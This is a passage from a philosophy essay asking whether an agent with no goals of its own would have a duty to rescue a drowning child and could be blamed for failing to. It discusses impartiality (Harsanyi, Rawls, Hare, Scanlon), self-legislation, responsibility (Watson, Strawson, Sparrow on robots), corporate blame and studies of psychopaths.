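Nagel's version of the argument doesn't mention holiness. After a car crash on a lonely road, you run to a house to get help for your badly injured friends. The old woman there is frightened and locks herself in the bathroom. You could probably make her say where her car keys are by twisting her small grandson's arm until he screamed. The boy's pain would be a much smaller evil than your friends' injuries, so if you had only agent-neutral reasons to reduce suffering, you should do it. Nagel thinks you also have a powerful agent-relative reason not to. To twist the boy's arm, you have to aim at his pain, and twist harder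 if he isn't yet in enough of it, although pain should repel us.

This might apply to any agent that can have aims, including one that began with none. But it works only if the pain is something the agent should avoid, which means the boy's suffering must already matter. It also doesn't rule out doing nothing, since an agent that leaves a child in the water isn't aiming at her death.

Duncan doubts that Murphy can separate the two duties so neatly. If a requirement to respect creatures doesn't improperly limit God's discretion, it's hard to see why a requirement to help them would. He also thinks that if intending evil is incompatible with holiness, indifference to evil should be too.

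Cuneo and Strabbing suggest a different line, which depends on whether there is a victim. They think God may have no moral requirement to create happy people, since nobody would be wronged if he didn't. But he may be required not to create people who live in misery, because they would have a right to complain. The child at the pond is a victim whether the agent pushes her in or leaves her there, so she can complain in either case, though perhaps not equally.

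A complaint about not being helped is often weaker than a complaint about being harmed, because helping people usually takes more sacrifice than not harming them. But the agent at the pond gives up nothing by rescuing the child. Someone who accepts that the child's worth requires the agent not to push her in, but denies that it requires the agent to pull her out, would have to say that she has no claim on a stranger's help even when helping takes no sacrifice. In that case, a passer-by who loves children has no duty to rescue her either.

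## Ask whether the agent could endorse the principle impartially

People who disagree about whether the child has a claim on a stranger's help could ask which rule they would choose if none of them could favour themselves. A man who walks past the pond every day may dislike a duty to rescue, and a mother whose children play there may want a strict one, so neither is well placed to choose for everybody. *Impartial endorsement* means accepting a principle without giving special weight to one's own position. The agent at the pond seems suited to this because it has no interests to favour, but without interests it might not choose anything. Philosophers designed the best-known procedures for people who have interests.

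### Four ways to choose

The economist John Harsanyi imagined someone choosing between societies, with an equal chance of becoming any member of the one she picks. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, traces the idea to Harsanyi in 1953 and, independently, to William Vickrey in 1945. In Harsanyi's later version, she judges each position by the tastes of the person who occupies it, so she has to consider a fisherman's life as he finds it, even if boats make her sick. Because she is equally likely to be anyone, she does best to choose the society in which people fare best on average.

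John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), gives his choosers less information than Harsanyi does. In the *original position*, they choose principles of justice behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing whether they are rich or poor, what talents they have or what they value. They know only that they have some plan of life, and that rights, opportunities and income will help them pursue it. Harsanyi's chooser knows what everyone wants, but not which of them she will be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that Rawls hides people's desires because an unjust society may have shaped them. If most people in a segregated town want to keep it segregated, a chooser who counts that desire will build the injustice into her principles.

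Rawls thinks his choosers should follow the *maximin* rule, which is to pick the option whose worst outcome is best. They can choose only once, so they should make sure they could live with the result even if they turned out to be among the worst-off.

The British philosopher R. M. Hare argued for impartiality without using a veil. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he describes a driver who wants to park where someone has left a bicycle. The cyclist would rather nobody moved it. Hare thinks that if the driver fully imagines what it is like to be the cyclist, he will want the bicycle left alone in the imagined case where he is the cyclist, as strongly as the cyclist does. He then weighs this preference against his wish to park as if both were his own. If the wish to park is stronger, he ought to move the bicycle.

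In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People object to a principle on their own behalf, without having to imagine being someone else, and we compare their objections one at a time. In Scanlon's example, Jones is getting painful electric shocks in the transmitter room of a television station, and the engineers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks they must free him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has an objection as strong as Jones's.

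### Three people and two principles

Suppose Ann, Bill and Carol have to live under either principle A or principle B, and the numbers show how well off each person would be.

| | Ann | Bill | Carol | Average | Worst position | Largest loss compared with the other principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle A | 9 | 9 | 1 | 6.33 | 1 | 4 (Carol) |
| Principle B | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 (Bill) |

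Harsanyi's chooser picks A because its total is 19 rather than 18, so its average is higher. Hare's chooser also picks A if the numbers measure the strength of people's preferences. Rawls's choosers pick B because its worst position is 5 instead of 1. Rawls would count rights and income rather than satisfaction, but the comparison works the same way.

Comparing individual complaints also favours B. Carol is worse off by 4 under A than under B, while Ann is worse off by 2 and Bill by 3 under B than under A. Ann and Bill lose 5 between them, but neither can add the other's complaint to their own, and Carol's is larger than either. This is a rough version of Scanlon's test, since he doesn't think every reasonable objection is about how well off someone is.

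Minimax regret, a rule for choosing without probabilities, uses the same numbers. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists it alongside maximin. Someone who chose A and turned out to be Carol would regret missing 4, while the most anyone could regret after choosing B is 3. So a self-interested person who wanted to minimize her greatest possible regret would also choose B. But she would be worrying about her own regret, whereas Scanlon is concerned with what we can say to Carol.

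Comparing complaints doesn't always give Rawls's answer. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagines a society of one doctor and two patients with pneumonia, where the doctor has only enough antibiotic to treat one of them. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi argues that maximin gives the drug to the cancer patient because he is worse off, even though it would help the other patient far more. The otherwise healthy patient has the larger complaint, since he would lose decades of life without the drug. Rawls could fairly answer that he meant his principle for a society's basic institutions, not for a doctor's decision about a single dose.

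Harsanyi also thought that anyone who followed maximin could never cross a street, because a car might hit them. Rawls agreed that the rule is usually bad, but thought it reasonable to protect one's basic liberties in the original position, much as people insure their houses. In a remark quoted in a Pomona College handout, he objected that there seem to be "no objective grounds" for assuming that one is equally likely to be anybody. Mongin likewise points out that Harsanyi moves from impartiality to ignorance, and then from ignorance to equal chances, and that neither step is logically required.

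These disagreements don't affect the pond case. Suppose that a duty of easy rescue leaves a passer-by at 99, because her shoes are wet, and the child at 100. Without the duty, the passer-by is at 100 and the child at 0. The duty raises both the average and the worst position, and the child's complaint against having no duty is 100 times as large as the passer-by's complaint against having one. If the agent is in the passer-by's place, the complaint about the shoes disappears. So all four procedures support a duty to rescue, provided that whoever carries out the procedures has the right concerns.

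### What the chooser has to care about

Suppose the agent takes the place of Harsanyi's chooser. If it imagines each position while keeping its own tastes, as Vickrey's chooser would, it wants nothing in any of them, so every number in the table becomes 0 and it has no reason to prefer either principle. In Harsanyi's later version it has to judge the positions by the tastes of Ann, Bill and Carol, so it gets the right numbers. But it still has to prefer ending up in a good position to ending up in a bad one. An agent that doesn't mind how it fares could know that it had a one in three chance of being Carol and not care which principle it got.

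Mongin distinguishes this kind of knowledge from concern. A historian may understand a dead king thoroughly without wishing him well, and can use that knowledge for any purpose. Harsanyi's chooser needs what Mongin calls *extended preferences*, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and another person in another. Mongin argues that people who know all the same facts could still have different extended preferences. A worried banker might prefer to be a poor, lighthearted shoemaker, while the shoemaker would prefer to be rich and worried. Mongin concludes that Harsanyi can't get all the way from impartiality to utilitarianism. The agent can't make Harsanyi's choice at all, because it has no extended preferences.

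Rawls's choosers also need a stake, though not necessarily a selfish one. He calls them "mutually disinterested", meaning they aren't trying to benefit each other, but the plans of life they want to protect may be full of concern for other people. The widower who mows his daughter's lawn could take part because he would want to secure what he needed to keep helping her. The agent at the pond has no plan of life to protect. If it believed the veil was hiding one from it, its choice would rest on a mistake.

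This affects the duty to rescue. Rawls argues that people in the original position would accept a duty of mutual aid, largely because everyone's life goes better when they can count on others in an emergency. That is a good reason for someone who might be in danger and would want help, but an agent without goals wouldn't care whether anyone rescued it.

Rawls had considered giving his choosers some benevolence instead, but he thought this would not lead them to a definite choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with the question of whether they should care about others half as much as about themselves, or a fifth as much. Rawls avoids the problem by keeping the choosers from knowing who they are. A woman who cares how her life goes but doesn't know which life is hers has to pay attention to every life she might be leading. In effect, the veil spreads her concern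 for herself evenly over everybody, but it can't do this for the agent, which has no concern for itself.

In his later work, Rawls described the choosers as trustees who act for other people. This looks more promising, but it can't explain how the agent comes to have a duty to the child, because a trustee already has a duty to the person she represents. A solicitor can get a good settlement for a client she dislikes, and the agent could perhaps represent the child in the same way. But a solicitor works for her fee, or because she thinks she owes her client her best efforts. A fee wouldn't move the agent, so it would have to think it owed the child its best efforts.

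Hare's procedure seems to need less. On his view, an agent that fully represents the child's terror and her wish to live will want to be rescued in the imagined case where it is the child. It takes on this preference from her without having had any of its own, and it has nothing to weigh against it. So if it makes any judgment about what people in its actual position ought to do, it will judge that they ought to rescue her.

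Hare supports this with a claim about the word "I". He thinks that regarding the person who is going to the dentist tomorrow as myself already involves wanting that person not to suffer. This is true of most of us, but the agent doesn't mind what will happen to it tomorrow, so it is hard to see why it would mind what happens to it in an imaginary case. Hare could answer that the agent is imagining having the child's preferences, which include a very strong preference to survive. But people can represent a preference without sharing it, as a chess player does when she works out what her opponent wants in order to stop him getting it.

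Hare also accepts that an *amoralist* could consistently refuse to make any moral judgments, or judge that everything is permissible. His main reply is that most people who tried to live this way would be worse off. The agent at the pond can ignore that reply for the same reason it can ignore Hobbes's argument.

Scanlon's procedure suits the agent better because the agent doesn't have to imagine wanting anything. It only has to notice that the child has a very strong objection to a principle that lets people leave her in the water, and that nobody has a comparable objection to a principle that requires a rescue. An agent with nothing to gain couldn't take part in Gauthier's bargain, but it can follow Scanlon's procedure, because its having no objection of its own doesn't weaken anyone else's.

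We still need to know why the agent should care whether the child could reasonably reject what it does. Scanlon thinks we all have reason to act in ways we can justify to other people, whether or not we want to. He therefore rejects claim (2), that every reason depends on a goal. If he is right, the agent has a reason to rescue the child. But someone who accepts claim (2) can follow his comparison of complaints and still deny that it gives the agent a reason.

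### Merely reasonable agents

Rawls briefly considers an agent like this one in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He thinks people have two *moral powers*, the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of their own good. He calls agents with only a sense of justice *merely reasonable*, and says they would have no aims of their own to pursue by cooperating fairly with others. A merely rational agent, such as the shepherd with the ring, has aims but no sense of justice.

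It isn't obvious that the goal-free agent is merely reasonable. Rawls defines a sense of justice as the capacity to understand and apply principles of justice and to be moved by an effective desire to act from them. An agent that always had this desire would have a very general goal. But the goal-free agent might have the capacity before it has the desire, just as someone who knows no Welsh may be able to learn it. The thought that justice requires a rescue could then give the agent its first desire to do something just.

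The other moral power is also a capacity, in this case to form a view of what would make one's own existence go well. The agent can come to aim at saving the child, but this doesn't show that it has that capacity, because an agent can aim to rescue someone without having any such view.

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) use Rawls's two powers to argue that an AI system without feelings could in principle be a person. The systems they have in mind would have conceptions of their own good, and therefore goals. But the paper also explains what an agent with only a sense of justice would be like. It starts from the idea that respecting people involves justifying to them how we treat them. An agent with only a sense of justice could offer such a justification but wouldn't need to receive one, because it would have no ends that other people could help or hinder.

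Suppose the villagers decide to drain the pond. They should justify the decision to the people who fish there, but they don't have to justify it to the agent, because it has no use for the pond. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that such an agent might still have a claim to certain kinds of treatment. They compare it to animals, which Rawls thinks we owe compassion rather than justice. But an agent with no welfare might not have that claim.

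The agent still has to justify its own conduct. If five children want a cake and a sixth has already eaten, the sixth may be the best person to cut it. Nobody owes him a slice, but he still has to cut fair slices for the others. The agent may likewise have to justify itself to the drowning child even if nobody has to justify anything to the agent. If this is right, Haksar was wrong to doubt that an agent could have full duties without being owed anything.

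Rawls might disagree, because he treats both moral powers as necessary for being a full and equal member of society. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say that an agent with no conception of its good would have no interest in joining a scheme of cooperation. An agent that never joins may have no duties that depend on membership, such as paying its share towards the roads. But Rawls also recognises natural duties that don't depend on joining anything, including duties to help people in need and not to harm the innocent. He attributes these to human beings as such, so it is less clear whether they bind an agent with only one of the two powers. His reasons for requiring both powers mostly concern who has a claim to a fair share, and the child isn't claiming a share.

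It is also unclear whether such an agent is committed to justice at all. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that people act from principles of justice, rather than merely in line with them, if they would keep to the principles even when breaking them would serve their interests. The agent passes this test too easily, as a lamp-post would, because breaking the principles never serves its interests. A better test is whether the agent acts when justice requires it to, which in the pond case means wading in.

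### Does endorsement make the duty?

Suppose the agent thinks about the principle of easy rescue and endorses it. Either the endorsement creates the agent's duty, or the agent recognises a duty it already had.

The idea that endorsing a principle creates the duty to follow it draws heavily on Kant, who held that moral law binds us because we give it to ourselves. This would explain how an agent could have a duty even if nobody could threaten or pay it. The agent could ask why it should obey a law that came from someone else, but it can hardly ask this about a law it gave itself.

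Hobbes raised the main objection in *Leviathan*. He says nobody can be bound only to himself, because whoever can bind can also release. Kant raised the same puzzle in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797): a person who imposed an obligation on himself could always release himself from it. If the agent endorses easy rescue on Monday but withdraws its endorsement on Tuesday as the child falls in, it seems to have no duty to save the child. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), Elizabeth Anscombe mocked the idea of legislating for oneself by comparing it to calling each of a man's decisions a majority vote, which he always wins by one to nil.

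A defender could answer that a law binds until someone repeals it, just as members of Parliament must obey the speed limit until Parliament abolishes it. This is true, but Parliament has a procedure for repealing laws, so we can tell whether a member has broken a law or the law has been repealed. Suppose the agent endorses a duty to rescue on Monday and fails to help someone in danger on Tuesday. If its own will is the only authority, there may be no difference between breaking its law and repealing it.

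Kantians will say that a rational agent can't repeal the moral law, because the law's content depends on reason and not on anyone's choice. This reply avoids the objection, but it means the law binds an agent whether or not the agent endorses it, so endorsement doesn't create the duty. The reply also brings back the problem of showing that reason alone requires a rescue. Neither the universal law test nor Korsgaard's argument established this for an agent that wants nothing.

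An agent might also refuse to endorse the principle, or never think about it. If only endorsement creates duties, that agent has none, and a murderer who never accepted a rule against killing had no duty not to kill. This is even worse than letting indifference cancel a duty, because the murderer only has to reject the rule, whereas the man who got rid of his concern for others had to take a pill to do it.

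Some duties do come from what we accept. A woman who signs up as a lifeguard acquires a duty to be at the pool at nine on Saturday. But she can't release herself by changing her mind on Friday night, because she has given her word to people who are relying on her. Her promise also didn't create the principle that people should keep their promises. If it had, she would have needed a second promise to keep the first, a third to keep the second, and so on. The agent could acquire a duty by taking the same job, but the child in the pond needs help from whoever is there, and most passers-by have never promised to rescue anyone.

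One could avoid these problems by appealing to *hypothetical endorsement*. On this view, the agent has the duty because it would endorse the principle under the right conditions, whether or not it actually does. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that a hypothetical agreement isn't an agreement. Suppose a man would have sold his painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know it was valuable. If he learns its value on Tuesday, he isn't obliged to sell it for $100 after that just because he would have agreed on Monday.

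According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls uses hypothetical agreement to help us discover what our convictions about justice already commit us to, not to create obligations, and the principles remain justified even if we refuse to accept them. This answers Dworkin, but it means that we only recognise a duty when we endorse it, and that Rawls is addressing people who have convictions about justice. A landlord who believes in equal treatment but turns away foreign tenants isn't living up to his own beliefs. The agent at the pond may have no moral beliefs, in which case it can follow Rawls's argument and decline to accept the conclusion without being inconsistent.

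Rawls could still be right that the agent has a duty, just as a doctor can be right that a patient has measles even if nothing she says will convince him. But Rawls's argument gives *us* a reason to believe that the agent has a duty, and it doesn't start from anything the agent has to accept.

We can ask anyone who thinks hypothetical endorsement creates the duty why the agent, if impartial, would endorse the principle. If the reason is that the child will otherwise drown, her danger already explains why the agent should help, and the endorsement adds nothing. If there is no reason, the agent might just as well have endorsed a principle of counting the reeds. Plato's Socrates raises a similar problem in the *Euthyphro* when he asks whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it.

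Judith Jarvis Thomson put the objection to Scanlon's theory more bluntly. She couldn't believe that the reason it's wrong to torture babies for fun is that rules nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Scanlon answered that he was explaining what it is for an act to be wrong. This act is wrong, he said, because of the baby's suffering and death, which would also make it reasonable to reject any principle that allowed the torture. By the same reasoning, the duty to save the child in the pond comes from what will happen to the child without help.

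So endorsement doesn't create the duty to rescue, but asking what we could endorse impartially makes us less likely to be wrong about our duties. It helps us decide how much weight to give each person's claim when claims conflict, as Carol's conflicts with Ann's and Bill's. It also helps us notice when we are making excuses. A man who thinks wet shoes are a good reason to keep walking can ask whether he would accept that reason from someone else if he were the one in the water.

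### Impartial or indifferent

A judge who owns shares in a company shouldn't hear a case against it. We would want a judge with no shares to take over, but not one who also didn't care what either side deserved and decided by tossing a coin. That judge would be unbiased, but he wouldn't be doing his job. The agent at the pond has no personal stake in anything, and the question is whether it is more like a good judge or the one who tosses a coin.

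The example of Ann, Bill and Carol helps to show the difference. Let *w* be the weight that a chooser gives to each person's well-being. Someone who adds up well-being compares

19*w* under principle A with 18*w* under principle B.

If *w* is greater than zero, however small, A comes out ahead. If *w* is zero, the two principles tie. Someone who looks only at the worst position compares 1*w* with 5*w*, which also tie when *w* is zero. An indifferent chooser gives everyone the same weight, which is zero. So an impartial judge has to give people weight that is both equal and greater than zero.

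Harsanyi seems to have seen that impartiality isn't enough. Mongin quotes his description of the moral point of view as that of "a sympathetic but impartial observer", and he wouldn't have needed to add sympathy if impartiality were sufficient. Mongin also notes that "impartial" can mean either that a judge doesn't know which position is hers or that she treats everyone equally. The agent doesn't need that ignorance, because it won't favour itself even if it knows who it is, but this lack of bias doesn't give it any concern for the people it is judging.

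Giving people weight may not require sympathy, though. An examiner can mark a stranger's algebra paper correctly without caring whether he passes, because she knows that a right answer deserves a mark. Similarly, the agent could perhaps judge that the child's danger counts in favour of a rescue without feeling sorry for her or already wanting her to live. But that judgment would be correct only if the danger really does count, just as the examiner's mark is correct only if the answer is right. Having no stake makes the agent less likely to find excuses for ignoring the child, but it isn't a reason to think she matters.

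An agent that gives her no weight isn't neutral either. Suppose the child's mother is on the far bank and can't swim. She begs the agent to help, while a man beside her says that strangers owe each other nothing. If the agent does nothing because neither of them matters to it, the mother loses her daughter, which is the outcome the man's principle allows.

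## Decide whether the agent can be held responsible

Suppose the agent stays on the bank and the child drowns. Her mother tells the agent that it let her daughter die. If the agent had a duty to rescue the child, it broke that duty. But the mother is also blaming it, and people can fail in a duty without deserving blame. For example, the woman whose tyre burst on the way to her friend's daughter's school had an excuse, so nobody should blame her.

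The agent has no excuse of this kind. It saw the child, knew the water was shallow and could have waded in. If it doesn't deserve blame, that must be because, like a toddler, it isn't the sort of thing anyone can properly blame. This seems to threaten the duty as well, because Haksar's definition of a moral agent combines having duties with being accountable and open to praise and blame. But Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, points out that an agent might have some of these features without the others, and that Haksar doesn't say whether a moral agent needs all of them. Perhaps the agent can have a duty while being open to only some kinds of blame.

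### Expressing, answering and being liable

In *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996), the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two senses of responsibility. Suppose a woman gives up work she believes in for a dull, secure job. Her friends may think she has been cowardly, and they attribute the choice to her because it expresses what she values. Watson calls this *attributability*. But it isn't their business to punish her for it. If she had walked out on patients who were relying on her, those patients could have demanded better of her and imposed some sanction, even if only an angry letter. Watson calls this *accountability*.

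David Shoemaker added a third kind of responsibility in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). A person is *answerable* for something if it makes sense to ask for her reasons and expect her to have some. A mother may still love a son who has stolen from her, though she sees no reason to. Her love is attributable to her because it expresses who she is, but she may not be answerable for it.

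Whether the agent is responsible for staying on the bank instead of rescuing the child depends on what went on in its mind. It may never have thought of a rescue. A person can be blamed for not thinking of something when this shows how little he cares, as when a man forgets his wife's birthday three years in a row. The agent's failure to think of the child shows only that it had no goals, which we had already assumed.

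The agent is most clearly answerable if it considered a rescue and concluded that it had no reason to attempt one. It can give that conclusion as its answer, and if the mother tells it that the answer is wrong, it can understand her.

It may instead have concluded that it ought to save the child but done nothing. When people do this, some other desire usually explains it, such as a wish to stay dry. The agent had no other desire. If its judgments can never move it to act, it is permanently goal-free and couldn't have rescued anyone. If its judgments can move it but this one didn't, the failure looks more like a malfunction than a choice. The agent seems less to blame for this than it would be for reaching a bad conclusion, even though it knew what it ought to do.

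Watson thinks accountability has to meet standards of fairness, because sanctions hurt, and nobody should have to bear one without a reasonable chance of avoiding it. If sanctions don't hurt the agent, the villagers can't treat it unfairly by being angry with it, but it is also hard to see what their anger would achieve.

### Whether indifference is ill will

P. F. Strawson, Galen Strawson's father, thought that philosophers had paid too little attention to this kind of anger. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), he argued that holding people responsible consists largely in being prone to feelings such as resentment, gratitude and indignation, which he called *reactive attitudes*. We have these feelings in response to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that people show us. If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but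 you will resent him only in the second case.

Your resentment will fade if you learn that somebody pushed him. It will also fade if you learn that he is a small child or has severe delusions, but in that case your whole view of him will change too. Strawson says we take an *objective attitude* to such people and think about how to manage, treat or train them instead of quarrelling with them. The villagers might take this attitude to the agent and put a fence round the pond.

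The agent bore the child no ill will, since it didn't want her to drown. But Strawson says we resent indifference as well as ill will. *Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) quotes the philosopher Nomy Arpaly on the difference. On her account, someone with ill will responds to sinister reasons, which are never reasons to act morally, while someone who is indifferent has too little good will because they respond too little to moral reasons. A cyclist may rightly resent a driver who swerves to hit her out of ill will, but also one who has too little good will to bother checking his mirror.

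An agent is deficient in good will only if it can respond to the reasons it ignores. A boulder that rolls into the road also has no good will towards cyclists, but it isn't deficient in good will because it can't respond to reasons. The goal-free agent can, so its indifference is closer to the driver's than to the boulder's.

The agent's indifference isn't quite the same as the driver's. Human indifference usually involves putting something else first. The man who left a child in the water to catch his bus showed that the bus mattered more to him. Nothing mattered to the agent, including the child. The mother may not find that any easier to forgive, but she can't accuse the agent of preferring its own convenience, which is a large part of what we usually resent in people who don't help.

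Strawson might also doubt that the agent could take part in the relationships in which resentment makes sense, because it would never feel hurt by a friend or grateful to one. But these relationships can be one-sided. A very forgiving woman may never resent anything her brother does, and he can still resent her when she breaks a promise to him. In *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* (1987), Watson interprets the reactive attitudes as ways of addressing a demand to someone, which make sense only if that person can understand the demand. The agent understands what the mother is saying to it, though it probably can't feel remorse if remorse has to hurt.

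### Sparrow on punishment and suffering

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, argues that something that can't suffer can't be responsible at all. He asks who would be to blame if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. Its programmers may have warned the army that it might attack the wrong targets. The officer who sent it into battle couldn't control it, if it really chose its own targets. That leaves the machine, and Sparrow's argument against blaming it goes roughly like this:

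1. To hold someone morally responsible is to regard them as a proper target of blame or praise, and consequently of punishment or reward.
2. So nobody can be responsible unless we can at least conceive of punishing or rewarding them.
3. Nothing counts as punishing someone unless it makes them suffer.
4. A machine without feelings can't suffer.
5. So such a machine can't be morally responsible.

Sparrow concedes that an intelligent robot would probably have internal states that work like desires, and that frustrating them might seem to punish it. An army could dock its wages, lock it up or destroy it. But he thinks this might satisfy our need for revenge without being punishment. If a victim's relative asked whether the robot had suffered enough, it would be no use saying that the robot hadn't been able to log on and play chess. For the treatment to count as punishment, we would also have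 to regret it if the robot turned out to be innocent, and feel that we had seriously wronged the robot and owed it recompense.

The agent at the pond fails this test even more clearly than the robot. If the villagers locked it in a shed for a year and then discovered that it was miles away when the child drowned, they might owe it an apology for the false accusation, but it would have lost nothing that year, because it had no plans. Véliz makes this point without mentioning pain when she says that losing one's freedom is a punishment only for a being that values freedom. The only goal of the agent's that the villagers could frustrate might be to rescue somebody else, and it would be foolish to punish the agent by preventing a rescue.

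In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection to using such robots in war. The name fits, because Sparrow is concerned with what we could do to the robot afterwards. But blame is mainly about what someone did and why. A woman who learns that her dead grandfather informed on his neighbours can blame him, though it is too late to punish him. Sparrow could answer that her grandfather was at least capable of suffering for it while he was alive. That is true, but she would explain why she blames him by talking about the neighbours, not his capacity to suffer.

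Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers suggests the same thing. Child soldiers can make decisions and can certainly suffer, but he says they aren't proper objects of punishment because they don't understand the full moral significance of what they do or how a punishment is connected with it. The goal-free agent can understand both, though unlike the children it can't suffer.

Step 3 is also open to dispute. In *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965), Joel Feinberg argued that punishment differs from a mere penalty, like a parking ticket, because it expresses condemnation. The villagers can condemn the agent and permanently ban it from guarding the pond. Feinberg thought punishment also involved harsh treatment, so he might not have called this punishment. But the condemnation would make clear to everyone that the agent had done wrong, and the ban would keep other children safer.

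If Sparrow is right about punishment, the agent isn't accountable in any sense that includes painful sanctions. But he hasn't shown that it can't be answerable. The mother can still ask it for its reasons and tell it they were bad. Mill, who connected wrongness with punishment, could count that as blame.

### Companies and the people in them

Courts already hold some things liable that feel nothing, such as companies. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people, a disaster Philip Pettit discusses in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007). An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but a manslaughter prosecution of the company failed because English law at the time required a senior individual to be guilty too. Many people thought the company itself had escaped punishment it deserved, and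 Parliament later made it easier to convict companies of manslaughter.

Pettit argues that a company can deserve blame in its own right. He holds that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge which option is better and has control over which one it takes. These conditions include neither feelings nor goals, though companies do have goals. The goal-free agent seems to meet them once it is considering whether to wade in.

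A follower of Sparrow will say that the people in the company feel things on its behalf. A fine worries the directors and annoys the shareholders, and the staff may feel ashamed. Semler accepts that companies have conscious members, and that someone could therefore argue that consciousness is still necessary for moral agency. For this reason, she doesn't base her own argument on companies.

But the members who suffer often did nothing wrong. A pensioner who bought shares the day after a disaster loses money when the court fines the company. If a charity that trains guide dogs must pay a fine, its trustees may lose nothing, and the people who suffer most will be those who don't get a dog. It would be odd to call the charity responsible *because* these people will suffer. So a company's responsibility doesn't seem to depend on making the guilty suffer, even if fines would be useless in a world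 where nobody minded losing money.

Even so, companies are an imperfect comparison, because their directors understand moral reasons on their behalf and nobody does this for the agent. Legal liability is also a poor guide to moral responsibility. Under maritime law, a creditor can have a ship arrested for unpaid debts, though nobody thinks the ship is morally to blame for them.

### Psychopaths and the moral-conventional task

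To find out whether responsibility requires fear and concern, philosophers often look at people who have less of them than usual, mainly psychopaths. Psychopaths seem to reason normally and know the rules, but they feel little guilt or remorse about breaking them.

The best-known experiment uses a task that the psychologist Elliot Turiel developed for children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes the task in detail. A child hears about a pupil who hits another pupil and a pupil who talks in class without raising a hand, then says whether each act would still be wrong if the school had no rule against it. By age four, most children say that hitting would still be wrong but talking would be fine. Turiel took this to show that they already distinguish moral rules from conventions.

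In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of this task to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders, all charged with murder or manslaughter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as prisoners, while *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* says they had been admitted to psychiatric hospitals. The other offenders answered much as most adults do, but the psychopathic offenders answered the same way about both kinds of act.

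Neil Levy concluded that we should excuse psychopaths. In his view, they think hurting people is wrong only because it is against the rules, so to them it is no worse than double-parking. Cordelia Fine and Jeanette Kennett went further and denied that psychopathic offenders are moral agents. But the psychopaths Blair studied made the opposite mistake to the one Levy describes. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that they tended to say an act was wrong whatever anyone in authority said, even when it only broke a convention. Taken at face value, their answers mean they thought talking in class was wrong in the same way as assault. But they may have been trying to impress the experimenter with how seriously they now took the rules.

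In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried to deal with this problem by giving 109 prisoners a forced-choice version of the task, meant to make strategic answers harder. They measured psychopathy with the standard checklist and two other scales. Prisoners' total scores didn't predict how well they did on the task, and the researchers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

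This study was much larger than Blair's, and it should make us doubt any argument that relies heavily on his twenty offenders. But someone might sort the acts correctly by knowing what other people consider wrong, so the result doesn't show that psychopathic prisoners make moral judgments of their own.

The task may not measure what Turiel thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shoemaker points out that Blair's version depends heavily on how serious people think each act is. He challenges the assumption that people judge moral transgressions to be more serious than conventional ones. He also cites a study by Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker, in which ordinary children stopped distinguishing between the two when the examples seemed equally serious. If ordinary children can fail the task too, failing it is a poor reason to excuse a murderer.

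Manuel Vargas and Shaun Nichols gave a simpler reply to Levy. We blame people for breaking rules they regard as mere conventions, so even a psychopath who sees morality that way can deserve some blame. This seems right about double-parking, but it may not give the mother what she wants, because she isn't accusing the agent of breaking a village rule.

### Patients with damage to the front of the brain

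The philosopher Adina Roskies used a different group in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low at the front of the brain. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *moral judgment and motivation* includes among them Phineas Gage, the American railway foreman who survived an iron rod passing through his skull in 1848. The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues studied many later patients and called their condition "acquired sociopathy".

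Roskies drew on existing case studies from Damasio's group, in which patients could say what a person ought to do in a moral dilemma but often behaved badly or foolishly. They also didn't show the slight sweating that most people show when they see disturbing pictures. She argued that they made moral judgments without being motivated by them. If she is right, these patients are counterexamples to the strong view that anyone who judges that she ought to do something must be at least a little motivated to do it.

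Michael Cholbi replied that the patients have no moral beliefs, and only repeat what they learned before their injuries. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, answers that, by his own standards, Cholbi can explain their behaviour only if he accepts that they have such beliefs. Her argument seems stronger, because it would be strange if a brain injury left someone able to discuss a dilemma sensibly but took away every belief about it. A more serious problem is that sweating is a sign of emotion, and a person can be slightly motivated to do something without sweating. A patient who behaves badly may also have felt some motivation to behave well, but acted on a stronger desire.

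If Roskies is right, a person can judge that they ought to act without being moved to act. The agent at the pond could then conclude that it ought to save the child and still not act. It doesn't follow that every such agent would fail to act, or that one that did fail would deserve no blame.

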